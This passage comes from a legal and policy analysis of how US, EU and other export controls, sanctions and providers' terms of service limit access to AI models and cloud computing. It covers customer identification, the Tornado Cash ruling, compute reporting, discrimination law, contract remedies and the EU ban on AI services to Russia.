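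A developer could argue that the courts have already protected material nobody had yet made, because TikTok's future videos didn't exist either when Commerce issued its ban. But TikTok only carried videos that other people had finished, while a chatbot provider composes the answer for the customer, which is closer to the commissioned book. A provider would have a far better claim to protection for an online archive of old chatbot answers than for a live chatbot.

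The requirement that the material already exist comes from OFAC, not the statute. In 2011 the appeals court in Philadelphia deferred to OFAC's reading of the exemption and upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had sold software and advice to Iranian companies. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference to agencies in 2024, though it left earlier decisions standing. A court elsewhere could now decide for itself whether Congress meant to exclude material made to order from the exemption.

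OFAC has the better argument about agents that do technical work. A program that an agent writes for an Iranian factory is a custom-made service, much like Amirnazmi's advice. A chatbot that explains Persian poetry to a student is a harder case, and the TikTok rulings suggest judges would be reluctant to let the government ban it by calling it a business service. None of this protects renting out raw computing power, because it conveys no information until the customer supplies some.

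### Software that nobody owns

In August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on the SDN List. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mix many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace it. The Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers, had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided in *Van Loon* that OFAC had exceeded its power by sanctioning programs that nobody can change or switch off.

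The Fifth Circuit held that IEEPA lets the President block property, and that property must be something a person can own. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to alter or delete the programs. Nobody could keep others, including the North Koreans, from using them. The district court had compared the programs to a vending machine, but the Fifth Circuit rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

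Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts or services. The court found no contract, because there was no second party to agree to one, and no service, because a service involves human effort. It called the programs a tool that people use to perform a service. Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

Published weights resemble the Tornado Cash programs in that once thousands of people have copied the file, its developer can't recall it or stop them from running it. But many open-weight models come with a license that assumes the developer holds a copyright, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. The court distinguished the Tornado Cash programs from patents and copyrights, which people can own. If OFAC blocked a Chinese developer, it could therefore argue that any copyright in the weights was blocked property. A developer that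 had given up all its rights would be in a better position under *Van Loon*.

Even if OFAC blocks a model's developer, it might not restrict the published weights. While Tornado Cash was on the sanctions list, OFAC said people could still interact with its open-source code, but not use it to mix cryptocurrency. If OFAC treated a blocked developer's model similarly, people could study the weights, but it would still be unclear whether American companies could run them for customers.

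*Van Loon* is much less helpful to a host. The Tornado Cash programs run on a network that no single company controls, whereas model weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto a machine, and the owner of that machine can turn it off. An American company that runs an open-weight model for a customer in Tehran has a contract with that customer and can refuse the next request, regardless of who owns the weights.

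The court's other argument, that something done without human effort is not a service, fits a model's answers less well because the host's staff run the computers, maintain the software and manage the accounts. The court also accepted that a controllable program can help carry out a contract between its operator and a user. Every commercial host can upgrade its programs, and Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep this power may bring their programs back within OFAC's reach.

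The Supreme Court has also read IEEPA narrowly, though on a question further from hosting. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, it held by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court mainly distinguished regulating trade from taxing it, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress.

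The ruling leaves ordinary sanctions on services intact, because a ban on hosting a model for a blocked person does not impose a tax, and IEEPA expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" dealings in foreign-owned property. The ruling would matter if a President used IEEPA to charge foreign customers a fee for using American models.

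## Identifying the customers an order excludes

A provider can refuse the customers an order excludes only if it can identify them, and it often knows very little about its customers. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked cloud companies what information they collected before opening an account. The companies reported no uniform practice, except that they normally required an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

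Suppose a Canadian engineer lives in Toronto and works for an American software company. Her employer buys a coding assistant from a reseller, which forwards her prompts to the model's developer. The developer has a contract only with the reseller and may see only the reseller's servers in its logs. Whether an order excludes the engineer depends on which facts about her or her employer it uses as criteria.

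### Six tests

| Test | A rule that uses it | Evidence, and how to check it | How it fails | The Toronto engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Ban on certain cloud services to Russia | IP address, compared with billing address | VPNs, resellers' servers | Allowed: she is in Canada |
| Residence | Embargoes on Iran and Cuba | Billing address, phone number, payment card; proof of address | Borrowed cards, outdated addresses | Allowed: she lives in Canada |
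| Citizenship or immigration status | Deemed exports; the June 2026 order | Usually none; passport or green card | Stolen documents, borrowed accounts | Excluded by the June order: she is a foreign person |
| Headquarters | Section 744.24, on data centers | Company name and contract; business registers | Shell companies, hidden parents | Allowed: her employer is American |
| Ownership | OFAC's 50 percent rule | The customer's own statement; ownership databases | Nominee owners, long chains of companies | Allowed, unless blocked persons own half of her employer |
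| Intended use | End-use controls in part 744 | The customer's declaration, and prompts if the model is hosted; comparison with its line of business | Lies, front companies, mixed uses | Allowed for payroll software, but not for missile design |

A customer's location and country of residence usually match, but not when the customer is traveling abroad. If the engineer uses the service from a Tehran hotel, she is still a Canadian resident, but the service now goes to Iran. A provider that checks only billing addresses would miss this.

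Some tests apply to the company and others to the individual user. Under section 744.24, the engineer's employer is the customer, so what matters is that its headquarters are in the United States. The June order to Anthropic applied to every user, so it excluded her as a foreign person even though her employer was not one. It also excluded an American colleague in the same office, because it required a license for every destination outside the United States.

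Providers can rarely apply the ownership test from their own records. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that chip exporters use commercial platforms that trace owners through corporate filings. They warn that a platform with incomplete data may miss a well-hidden parent company, and that a check before the sale does not replace later monitoring. They also suggest comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business, but rate this method's effectiveness as low. A sophisticated buyer can set up a front company whose business would explain heavy use of computing power.

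Resellers make all six tests harder to apply. The developer can require a reseller by contract to check its customers, but the reseller may know only that it sold 500 licenses to an American company. That company may be the only one that knows a Canadian employee in Toronto has one of the licenses.

### Why the June order led to a shutdown

Commerce did not itself order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote that the order covered the company's "non-citizen employees". That is slightly too broad if "foreign person" had its usual meaning in the EAR, which excludes green-card holders and refugees. In that case, Anthropic had to distinguish between groups of non-citizens, as well as between citizens and non-citizens.

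Anthropic could have blocked foreign IP addresses quickly, but that would have missed foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle. It could have asked users to declare their status, but it would have risked a penalty for every false answer, because civil liability is strict. Checking documents would have meant collecting them from Americans too, because foreign customers could otherwise avoid the check by claiming to be American. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, had made this point about an earlier proposal. Anthropic would have had to start on a Friday evening and examine the papers of what it called "hundreds of millions of people".

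Identifying foreign persons was no easier among business customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that compliance could extend to API calls from companies' internal tools, autonomous agents and other platforms. An American bank that used Fable 5 in its code editor, for example, would have had to work out which of its programmers were foreign persons.

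With more time, a provider could probably apply a citizenship test without a shutdown. Anthropic could have reopened the models to companies that checked their own staff, since American employers already keep records of their workers' right to work. On June 26, Commerce instead named approved organizations and exempted their foreign employees. If the engineer's employer had been on that list, she could probably have used Mythos 5 from Toronto.

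### Identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American IaaS companies to identify their customers. It relied on IEEPA and executive orders from 2021 and 2023. It mainly wanted to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously.

The rule BIS proposed would have required providers to collect each customer's name, address, phone number, email address, payment details and IP addresses, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. For a company, providers would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent or had substantial control. The rule would have let providers choose how to verify identities and would not have required national identity numbers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' training runs for large models that could help with cyberattacks.

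These checks would not have been enough for sanctions compliance. If three blocked people each own 20 percent of a company, OFAC treats the company as blocked, but a provider that followed the proposal might have recorded none of them.

The proposal would also have missed the Toronto engineer. It covered machines on which customers run their own software, which leaves out most hosted models. Even if she had used rented GPUs, the account would have belonged to an American company, and providers would not have had to verify American customers. Resellers would have had to check their own customers, and an American provider would have had 30 days to drop a foreign reseller that failed to do so. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of a provider ignored who actually has access to customer information.

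BIS estimated that each check would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Its estimate of the total annual cost to the industry ranged from about $78,000 to $71.5 million, largely because it did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. Even the higher figure assumed that each company would check only 1,000 new accounts a year, which seems far too few for Amazon or Microsoft.

BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not finalized, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training and the checks by foreign resellers. The basic identity checks rested instead on the 2021 order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term.

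BIS has since imposed customer checks through chip licenses instead. Its January 2026 policy on selling certain chips to China requires the seller, such as Nvidia, to describe how the buyer will screen remote users. If the buyer will rent out the chips, the seller must also list every intended user that is located in China or seven other places, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. For a large Chinese cloud company, that list could be very long. The Toronto engineer would not be on it, but the buyer would still have to make sure that she was not working for a foreign military or a company on the Entity List.

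The conditions also bar the buyer's cloud customers from transferring model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s, because the laboratory couldn't name everyone who would download it.

For other chip sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies more on warning signs. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS tells sellers to be wary if they can't find out where a buyer or its parent is headquartered, if the buyer has a virtual office or shares an address with a listed company, or if the English and foreign-language versions of its website differ in suspicious ways. BIS also tells sellers to look for an assurance about Chinese users, which a GPU-rental firm can't honestly give if it has never asked where its customers are headquartered.

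### Measuring each customer's computing power

Providers can often measure how much a customer uses more reliably than they can establish who the customer is. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report large customers' total use to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. Providers would calculate it as

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

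FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training or running a model. Accelerators are AI chips, and utilization is the share of their peak speed that they actually reach. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a customer runs 800 of them for 30 days at 40 percent utilization, the total is

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 800 ≈ 8.2 × 10^23 operations.

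An audit of this kind would show that a customer running 700 H100s for a year at the same utilization did more than ten times as much computing as this customer. The section 744.24 threshold would not show this difference because it measures speed.

If a provider can't measure utilization, it has to assume a figure, and the result is only as accurate as that assumption. Customers can also divide their work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald think providers would need to share information. They acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need unusually large amounts of computing power. The total also doesn't show what a customer computed or for whom. The Toronto engineer's work, for example, would be counted in the reseller's total.

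*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggests that providers could at least distinguish training a model from running one without reading customers' data. A training cluster exchanges little data with the outside world, while a running model sends a steady stream of replies to many addresses. But in *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) doubt that a malicious user's computing use would be unusual enough for providers to detect misuse from it.

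### Privacy and cost

ITIF objected to the 2024 proposal, arguing that hackers would target the stored identity documents and that checking papers in many languages would delay new accounts. It said law-abiding foreign customers might then move to non-American clouds, while criminals used stolen identities. It also argued that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts which customer records providers may give the government, an objection that applies to reporting customers but not to checking their identities.

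Heim and Egan propose checking only the largest customers, which would avoid most of these problems. They estimated in 2023 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million on rented chips, so very few customers would face a check. Providers could identify those customers from billing records, without opening their files.

This reply also holds for the much lower threshold in section 744.24. At the price Heim and Egan assumed, $5 per chip per hour, renting the 758 H100s needed to exceed it would cost about $2.7 million a month. They note that customers usually had to negotiate with a provider to get more than 512 chips, so the provider can ask a customer of that size who owns it. The reply doesn't apply to an order like the one in June, under which Anthropic needed a license to answer even a single prompt from a foreign person.

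Avellar and Grunewald respond to the objection about stolen identities by arguing that a check can be useful even if it only makes evasion more expensive. That is reasonable for large rentals, where a front company has to find millions of dollars, but less convincing for a chatbot, where a foreign user may only need to borrow an American friend's account.

### When screening becomes discrimination

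A company that excludes too many people can violate the Immigration and Nationality Act, which forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit. The act protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many green-card holders. Employers may still discriminate where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

The EAR use the same act to define the protected individuals who do not count as foreign persons. An employer that applies the export rules exactly will therefore seldom violate the act. Employers risk violating it when they simplify the rules to "US citizens only" or demand more documents than they need. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case about its export compliance checks. The department had found that the company unnecessarily required green-card holders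 to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work.

Workers on temporary visas don't have this protection against citizenship discrimination, but federal law also forbids discrimination by national origin. An employer that kept a Canadian citizen away from a model because she was born in Iran would go beyond what the deemed-export rule requires.

The act covers employment, so a customer would need a different legal basis for a claim. Section 1981, a federal civil rights law, gives everyone within US jurisdiction an equal right to make contracts, but courts disagree about whether it bars private companies from discriminating against noncitizens. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce*, the Fifth Circuit rejected an Indian citizen's claim over a bank's refusal to issue a credit card. The Second Circuit held in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) that the law does cover such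 discrimination.

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is more promising for customers of the many AI companies based there. It forbids businesses in the state to discriminate by citizenship or immigration status, but allows discrimination based on "verified immigration status" where federal law requires it. A Canadian in San Francisco would have a weak claim against a provider that verified her immigration status and refused her under a valid BIS order. She would have a better one if the provider guessed from her name that she was foreign, or kept refusing her after BIS had lifted the requirement. The engineer in Toronto probably couldn't use either law, since each protects only people within its jurisdiction. Anthropic also avoided treating customers differently by citizenship when it shut off its models for everyone.

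## Restrictions in providers' own terms of service

US law lets an American developer sell chatbot subscriptions to most people in Shanghai, but OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse to. A provider's contract can repeat what export control and sanctions law already forbids, reserve the right to stop a service when the law requires it, or exclude customers the provider could lawfully serve. If a customer loses access, its chances of getting the service or its money back depend on which of these terms the provider relied on.

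### Clauses that repeat the law

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from giving anyone access "where it is prohibited under U.S. or other applicable international law". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for ensuring that its use complies with trade laws.

A provider remains legally liable despite these clauses. If a customer lets a blocked person use a hosted model, OFAC can still fine the provider, but the provider can suspend the customer or claim damages for breach of contract.

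OpenAI's version also goes further than the law. Customers must promise that none of their users is on a "Restricted Party List", which OpenAI defines to include BIS's Entity List. An OpenAI customer that let Zhipu query a hosted model would therefore break its contract, even though Zhipu's listing generally doesn't forbid this.

OpenAI also forbids customers from entering material that needs an export license. A chip designer who pasted controlled drawings into a chat might expose the drawings to OpenAI's foreign engineers, which could be a deemed export.

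### Clauses for stopping the service

Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the law prohibits the service. OpenAI may suspend a customer if "it is required to do so by law". An OpenAI customer can therefore dispute what the law requires, while an Anthropic customer has to show that the company's belief was unreasonable, which is much harder when lawyers disagree about how the law applies to hosted models.

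Amazon Web Services has long reserved the right to end its customer agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Because this wording includes requests, it would cover a provider that gave in to informal pressure without an order.

The June 2026 shutdown doesn't fit easily under a clause about legal prohibitions, since Commerce had not forbidden Anthropic to serve Americans in the United States. But Anthropic's terms, as they stood in November 2026, also allow it to suspend a service if there would be "a material increase in the cost" of providing it. Checking every user's nationality would surely have caused such an increase.

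### OpenAI's block on traffic from China

In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API. Shi (2024), in *US' OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*, reported that the block would begin on July 9 and cover the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau. OpenAI's list of 188 supported countries and regions did not include China.

BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that this was stricter enforcement of an existing policy. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from places it did not support, but gave no reason for excluding China. Alibaba and Zhipu promptly invited the affected developers to switch to their models.

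OpenAI lists only the places it supports and warns that "accessing or offering access" anywhere else may lead to suspension. It can therefore exclude a country by removing it from the list, without announcing or justifying a ban.

These restrictions can also outlast the laws that prompted them. After the United States lifted its main sanctions on Syria, a user of OpenAI's forum posted a *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, noting that other technology companies had already opened their services there.

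### Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned companies

Blocking traffic from China does not stop a Chinese company from getting access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic tried to close this gap in September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which bars organizations whose owners control them from regions it doesn't support, wherever the organizations operate. The ban includes any company "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered in those regions. It also covers companies controlled from Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

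Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their managers would rather not. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build military applications, or distill it to train competing models. An executive estimated the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes an outside commentator as saying that no major US AI company had publicly imposed such a ban before.

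Anthropic's ownership test resembles OFAC's 50 percent rule but requires more than 50 percent, so a company that is exactly half Chinese-owned does not meet it. Anthropic could still refuse that company, because majority ownership is only one example of the control it objects to.

The ban proved hard to enforce. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ant Financial and other Chinese companies had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "through workarounds" (cited in The News International, *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI*, 2026). The methods included overseas subsidiaries, VPNs and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) also names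 ByteDance and reports that Anthropic had stepped up its detection.

Anthropic updated its policy again on November 12, 2026. Using Claude from an unsupported region or reselling access without permission can now lead to an identity check, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* explains. The policy restricts access based on users' location and who owns their company, not their citizenship. Users with Chinese passports nevertheless reported mixed results. Some kept their accounts after a check, while one passed a review in October but lost access after another in November.

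Better checks also increase the provider's legal risk. If it investigates its customers' owners and learns that one of them works for Chinese military intelligence, it has the knowledge that many end-use controls require.

### Territorial limits in open-weight licenses

Some developers of open-weight models exclude whole territories in their licenses. In September 2024 Meta released versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images, but granted no rights in them to people living in the European Union or companies based there. Meta had earlier said it was withholding such models because Europe's regulation was unpredictable. Tencent's licenses for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

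Meta's exclusion does not apply to people who only use a product built on the model. A student in Lyon can use an American company's app that runs on Llama 3.2, but a company in Lyon can't use the weights to build such an app.

These limits may not bind everyone who has the weights. Someone who accepts the license before downloading the file has probably made a contract. Someone who copies the file from a colleague has not accepted the license, so the developer would need to sue for copyright infringement, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. If it does, the company in Lyon needs permission however it got the file. Otherwise, the developer can enforce the territorial limit only against people who accepted the license.

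A developer also can't easily extend an exclusion to people who already have a license. If Meta left Brazil out of its next license, Brazilian companies would normally keep their rights in the models they had already downloaded, unless the old license allowed Meta to withdraw those rights. Hugging Face, a model repository, lets developers require users to accept conditions before downloading and can refuse access from the European Union, but it has no control over copies people already have.

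A territorial limit may also bring the weights under the EAR for an American host. Tencent forbids distribution in the territories it excludes, so BIS could argue that those weights were never "published" under section 734.7. If that argument held, the host would need a license to send them to most companies on the Entity List.

### How a restriction passes down a chain of sellers

Many customers buy a model through a cloud company or a reseller. To apply its restrictions to them, the developer can contract with them directly. Anthropic (2024) did this in its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, which limited the customer "and its Users" to the countries Anthropic supported. Anthropic also contracts directly with US agencies that buy Claude through the reseller Carahsoft.

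If the developer has no contract with the final user, it has to rely on its own customer. Suppose a software company in Sydney builds a legal research tool on Claude and sells it through a reseller in Dubai, which then signs up the Dubai branch of a Shenzhen company.

The Sydney company has agreed that it is "responsible for all activity under its account", so it has broken its contract with Anthropic even if the reseller lied to it. Anthropic can suspend the whole account, which would cut off the Sydney company's Australian customers too. The Sydney company can claim against the reseller if their contract contains the same restriction. Anthropic can't sue the reseller for breach of contract because the two have no contract.

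So far nobody has necessarily broken the law. If the branch belonged to a blocked person, OFAC could fine Anthropic for providing the service. Anthropic would want the Sydney company to pay, but its terms don't help much. The customer must cover claims against Anthropic that arise from breaches of certain policies and use restrictions, but the export clause isn't listed among them. This duty also excludes claims that arise from Anthropic's own "violations of law". Outside this duty, Anthropic could recover no more than the Sydney company had paid it in the previous 12 months.

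OpenAI is better protected, since its customers must cover claims arising from any breach of the agreement, without a cap. But this obligation applies only to legal proceedings "filed by a third party", and a customer could argue that an OFAC penalty notice is not such a proceeding.

Sellers in the middle of a chain may not be able to find the offending user. In 2024, OpenAI warned one developer about traffic from unsupported countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*. The developer wanted to block the traffic but used several API keys for different projects and couldn't tell which one was responsible.

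A cloud company may also have a different policy from the developer whose model it sells. When OpenAI blocked Chinese API traffic in 2024, Microsoft said that nothing had changed for eligible Chinese customers of its Azure OpenAI service.

Customers have a similar problem when a developer withdraws a model. During the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether a managed service or secondary platform was still routing requests to the suspended models. Some software switches automatically to a developer's newest model, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without choosing it.

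### What a customer can claim after losing access

Suppose a company pays Anthropic $10,000 a month and loses $2 million in sales when a government order stops the service for six weeks. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit other damages to the previous year's fees, or $120,000. Anthropic also accepts "no liability" for the consequences of a suspension, so the company would probably recover nothing.

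| | Anthropic, commercial terms | OpenAI, standard agreement (May 2025) | OpenAI, US government buyers (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds for suspension | Anthropic reasonably believes the law prohibits the service | The law requires it | The law requires it, and only for as long as reasonably necessary |
| Damages for a suspension | None | Generally capped at the previous 12 months' payments | Generally capped at the previous 12 months' payments |
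| Refunds | Separate terms cover prepaid credits | None, unless the law or the agreement provides for one | Pro rata, if OpenAI discontinues a service the customer has contracted for |

A force majeure clause excuses a party that can't perform because of events beyond its control. OpenAI's clause names "governmental action" as one such event, while Anthropic's refers only generally to circumstances beyond a party's "reasonable control". A customer might argue that the June order was partly within Anthropic's control, since David Sacks said the company had refused to fix the problem that led to it. Even if an arbitrator accepted this argument, Anthropic could rely on its suspension clause.

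OpenAI's force majeure clause does not excuse payments, so a customer that has committed to spend $1 million a year could owe the money even during a suspension. If the agreement ends early, any unpaid part of the commitment usually becomes due at once. The customer could argue under general contract law that it need not pay for a service it never received, but negotiating a refund in advance would be much safer. OpenAI accepted both the pro rata refund and the narrower suspension clause in the version of the agreement for government buyers.

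Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access in June "without any contractual remedy". That is probably right for customers on the standard terms, though a large company may have negotiated better terms.

### Nayara Energy against Microsoft

For a customer that depends on a service, a court order restoring it can be worth far more than damages. The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on July 18, 2025. Microsoft then cut off the company's email, Teams and other services, and Nayara sought a court order that month to restore them. Russia's Rosneft owns 49 percent of Nayara, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*. That stake would not by itself trigger OFAC's 50 percent rule.

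Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and asked for an interim injunction. It complained that Microsoft was keeping it from "its own data" despite "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It also argued that Microsoft had given no notice and that EU sanctions do not bind anyone in India or the United States. S&P Global quotes Nayara's complaint about Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of those sanctions and notes that the company has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity.

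Dhanam's *Delhi HC notice to Microsoft over suspension of services to Russia-backed Nayara* reports that the court told Microsoft to respond. The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025) reports that Microsoft restored the services just before the hearing on July 30. Nayara then said that the court had disposed of the petition in its favor, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) describes the outcome as a ruling for the company. But the court had little left to decide, because Microsoft had already restored the services. The case is better evidence that a lawsuit can get services restored within a few days than of whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend them.

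Nayara's best argument would be strong against a clause like OpenAI's, because a provider relying on a legal requirement must identify a law that binds it. Under a clause like Anthropic's, Microsoft would need only a reasonable belief that EU law prohibited the service, and a multinational with European subsidiaries could plausibly have held that belief.

Anthropic's terms would also make it harder for a customer to sue in India, as Nayara did. They require arbitration for most disputes, and although a customer may still ask a court for an injunction, an Indian customer has agreed to do so in California. An Indian judge might not enforce that agreement if a large refinery had lost access to its email.

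### Whether breaking the terms is a crime

A company in Hangzhou that uses Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore breaks Anthropic's terms, but does not necessarily violate export controls or sanctions. If it does not, American prosecutors would need to rely on another law, most obviously the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids using a computer without authorization or exceeding the authorization given.

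Courts have been reluctant to treat ordinary breaches of a website's terms as crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a license plate database had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court worried that the government's reading of the act would make it a crime to break a website's terms.

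The risk is greater for someone who returns after the provider has shut them out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook without authorization when it kept using the site after a cease-and-desist letter and evaded a block on its IP addresses. A Chinese company that opens new accounts through a VPN after Anthropic has closed its old ones and told it to stay away is in a similar position. Using a stolen passport to pass an identity check would be a crime in any case.

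### Whether voluntary bans lead to compulsory ones

A voluntary ban makes a similar law easier to propose. If leading developers already refuse Chinese-owned companies, they can hardly object that an ownership test is impossible to apply, and they have already given up the revenue. They may prefer a law, because it would also bind competitors willing to take the customers they turned away. When it announced its 2025 ban, Anthropic called for "strong export controls", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly advocated technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

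A system built to enforce one ban may be of little use for enforcing another. By June 2026, Anthropic had been excluding Chinese-owned companies for nine months and had begun checking some users' identities, but it still could not separate foreign persons from Americans when the Commerce Department told it to. The workarounds revealed in July also suggest that the ownership test is not easy to enforce.

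A company's contract also gives the government no new legal power. Anthropic can choose to refuse a customer in Shanghai, but to order that refusal, BIS has to show that serving the customer involves an export or another activity it may regulate. Officials may see less need to settle whether BIS has that authority while the largest developers already exclude Chinese customers, but a developer can drop a voluntary ban at any time.

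## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China, and conflicts between them

A provider with subsidiaries, machines or staff abroad must also obey local law, which is sometimes stricter than American law. Since November 2025, for example, EU law has forbidden European providers to sell hosted models or GPU time to companies in Russia, while American sanctions don't clearly forbid either. Compliance is harder when one country penalizes a company for obeying another country's order.

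### European export controls

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation, controls civilian items with military uses. Under the regulation, a company exports software or technology if it transmits it electronically to a place outside the EU or makes it available electronically to someone there. This definition is probably broader than the American concept of release, which excludes potential access. A laboratory in Paris that gives a colleague in Singapore access to a folder of controlled designs has arguably exported them even if the colleague never opens it.

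It is unclear whether a provider makes a program "available" abroad when a foreign customer runs it on a European server without getting a copy. National authorities issue the licenses and apply the rules, so a provider could get one answer in Germany and another in the Netherlands. The rules on storage are clearer. A developer that backs up controlled technology on a server in Virginia has transmitted it out of the EU, and the regulation has no express exemption for encrypted data like the American one.

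These questions currently rarely matter for AI models because the EU's control list does not appear to have an entry for model weights. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) describes new controls on quantum computing, chipmaking, biosecurity and advanced materials. The list also exempts software and technology that anyone may pass on, and copyright restrictions alone don't remove that exemption.

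An unlisted model can still need a license under the regulation's catch-all clauses. If a national authority informs an exporter that an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, the exporter needs a license, much as it would after an is-informed letter from BIS. An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a license. Another clause covers unlisted surveillance tools that might be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. It might cover a model built to sift intercepted messages, but probably not a general chatbot.

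The regulation also covers technical assistance, which includes advice and training given electronically. A model's answer is closer to technical assistance than to an export of the model. But the control applies only to help with listed items that may be intended for the weapons or military uses in the first catch-all clause. If a model generated instructions for repairing a listed machine tool for a missile plant, its provider might need a license. Most other technical answers would be unaffected.

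A French or German authority could therefore stop a named developer's exports by sending it a notice. The European Commission has no equivalent power under the regulation.

### The EU's ban on AI services to Russia

EU sanctions on Russia restrict AI services directly, whether or not a service counts as an export. In October 2025 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added two prohibitions to Article 5n of its main Russia regulation. The text (Council of the EU, 2025) forbids AI services that consist of "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference". It also forbids high-performance computing, including access to GPUs, and quantum computing services. The recitals of *Verordnung (EU) 2025/2033 des Rates* (Council of the EU, 2025) state that these services help strengthen Russia's technological capabilities.

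The prohibitions took effect on November 25, 2025. Providers had a month's notice, but the Council made no general exception for existing contracts.

The European Commission's FAQ *Provision of Services* (2026) gives examples of the prohibited services, including hosted models for writing text, making images, translating, transcribing speech and generating code. A provider also can't offer a platform on which a Russian company trains, fine-tunes or runs its own model. The computing ban covers GPU-powered virtual machines, whole servers and time on supercomputers.

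The ban has no minimum size, although the Commission describes its aim as blocking "large-scale computational power". A European provider can't rent even one GPU to a Moscow bank, whereas section 744.24 of the EAR allows a Chinese company to rent several hundred.

Article 5n covers services to the Russian government and to organizations established in Russia, but not services to individuals. A French company may let a student in Moscow use its chatbot, but it may not sell her university a subscription. The article also covers services to a Russian company's Berlin branch, because a branch is legally part of the company. It does not cover services to a Berlin subsidiary unless they actually benefit the Russian parent. For example, if the subsidiary rented GPUs to train a model for the head office in Moscow, the provider would be supplying the head office indirectly.

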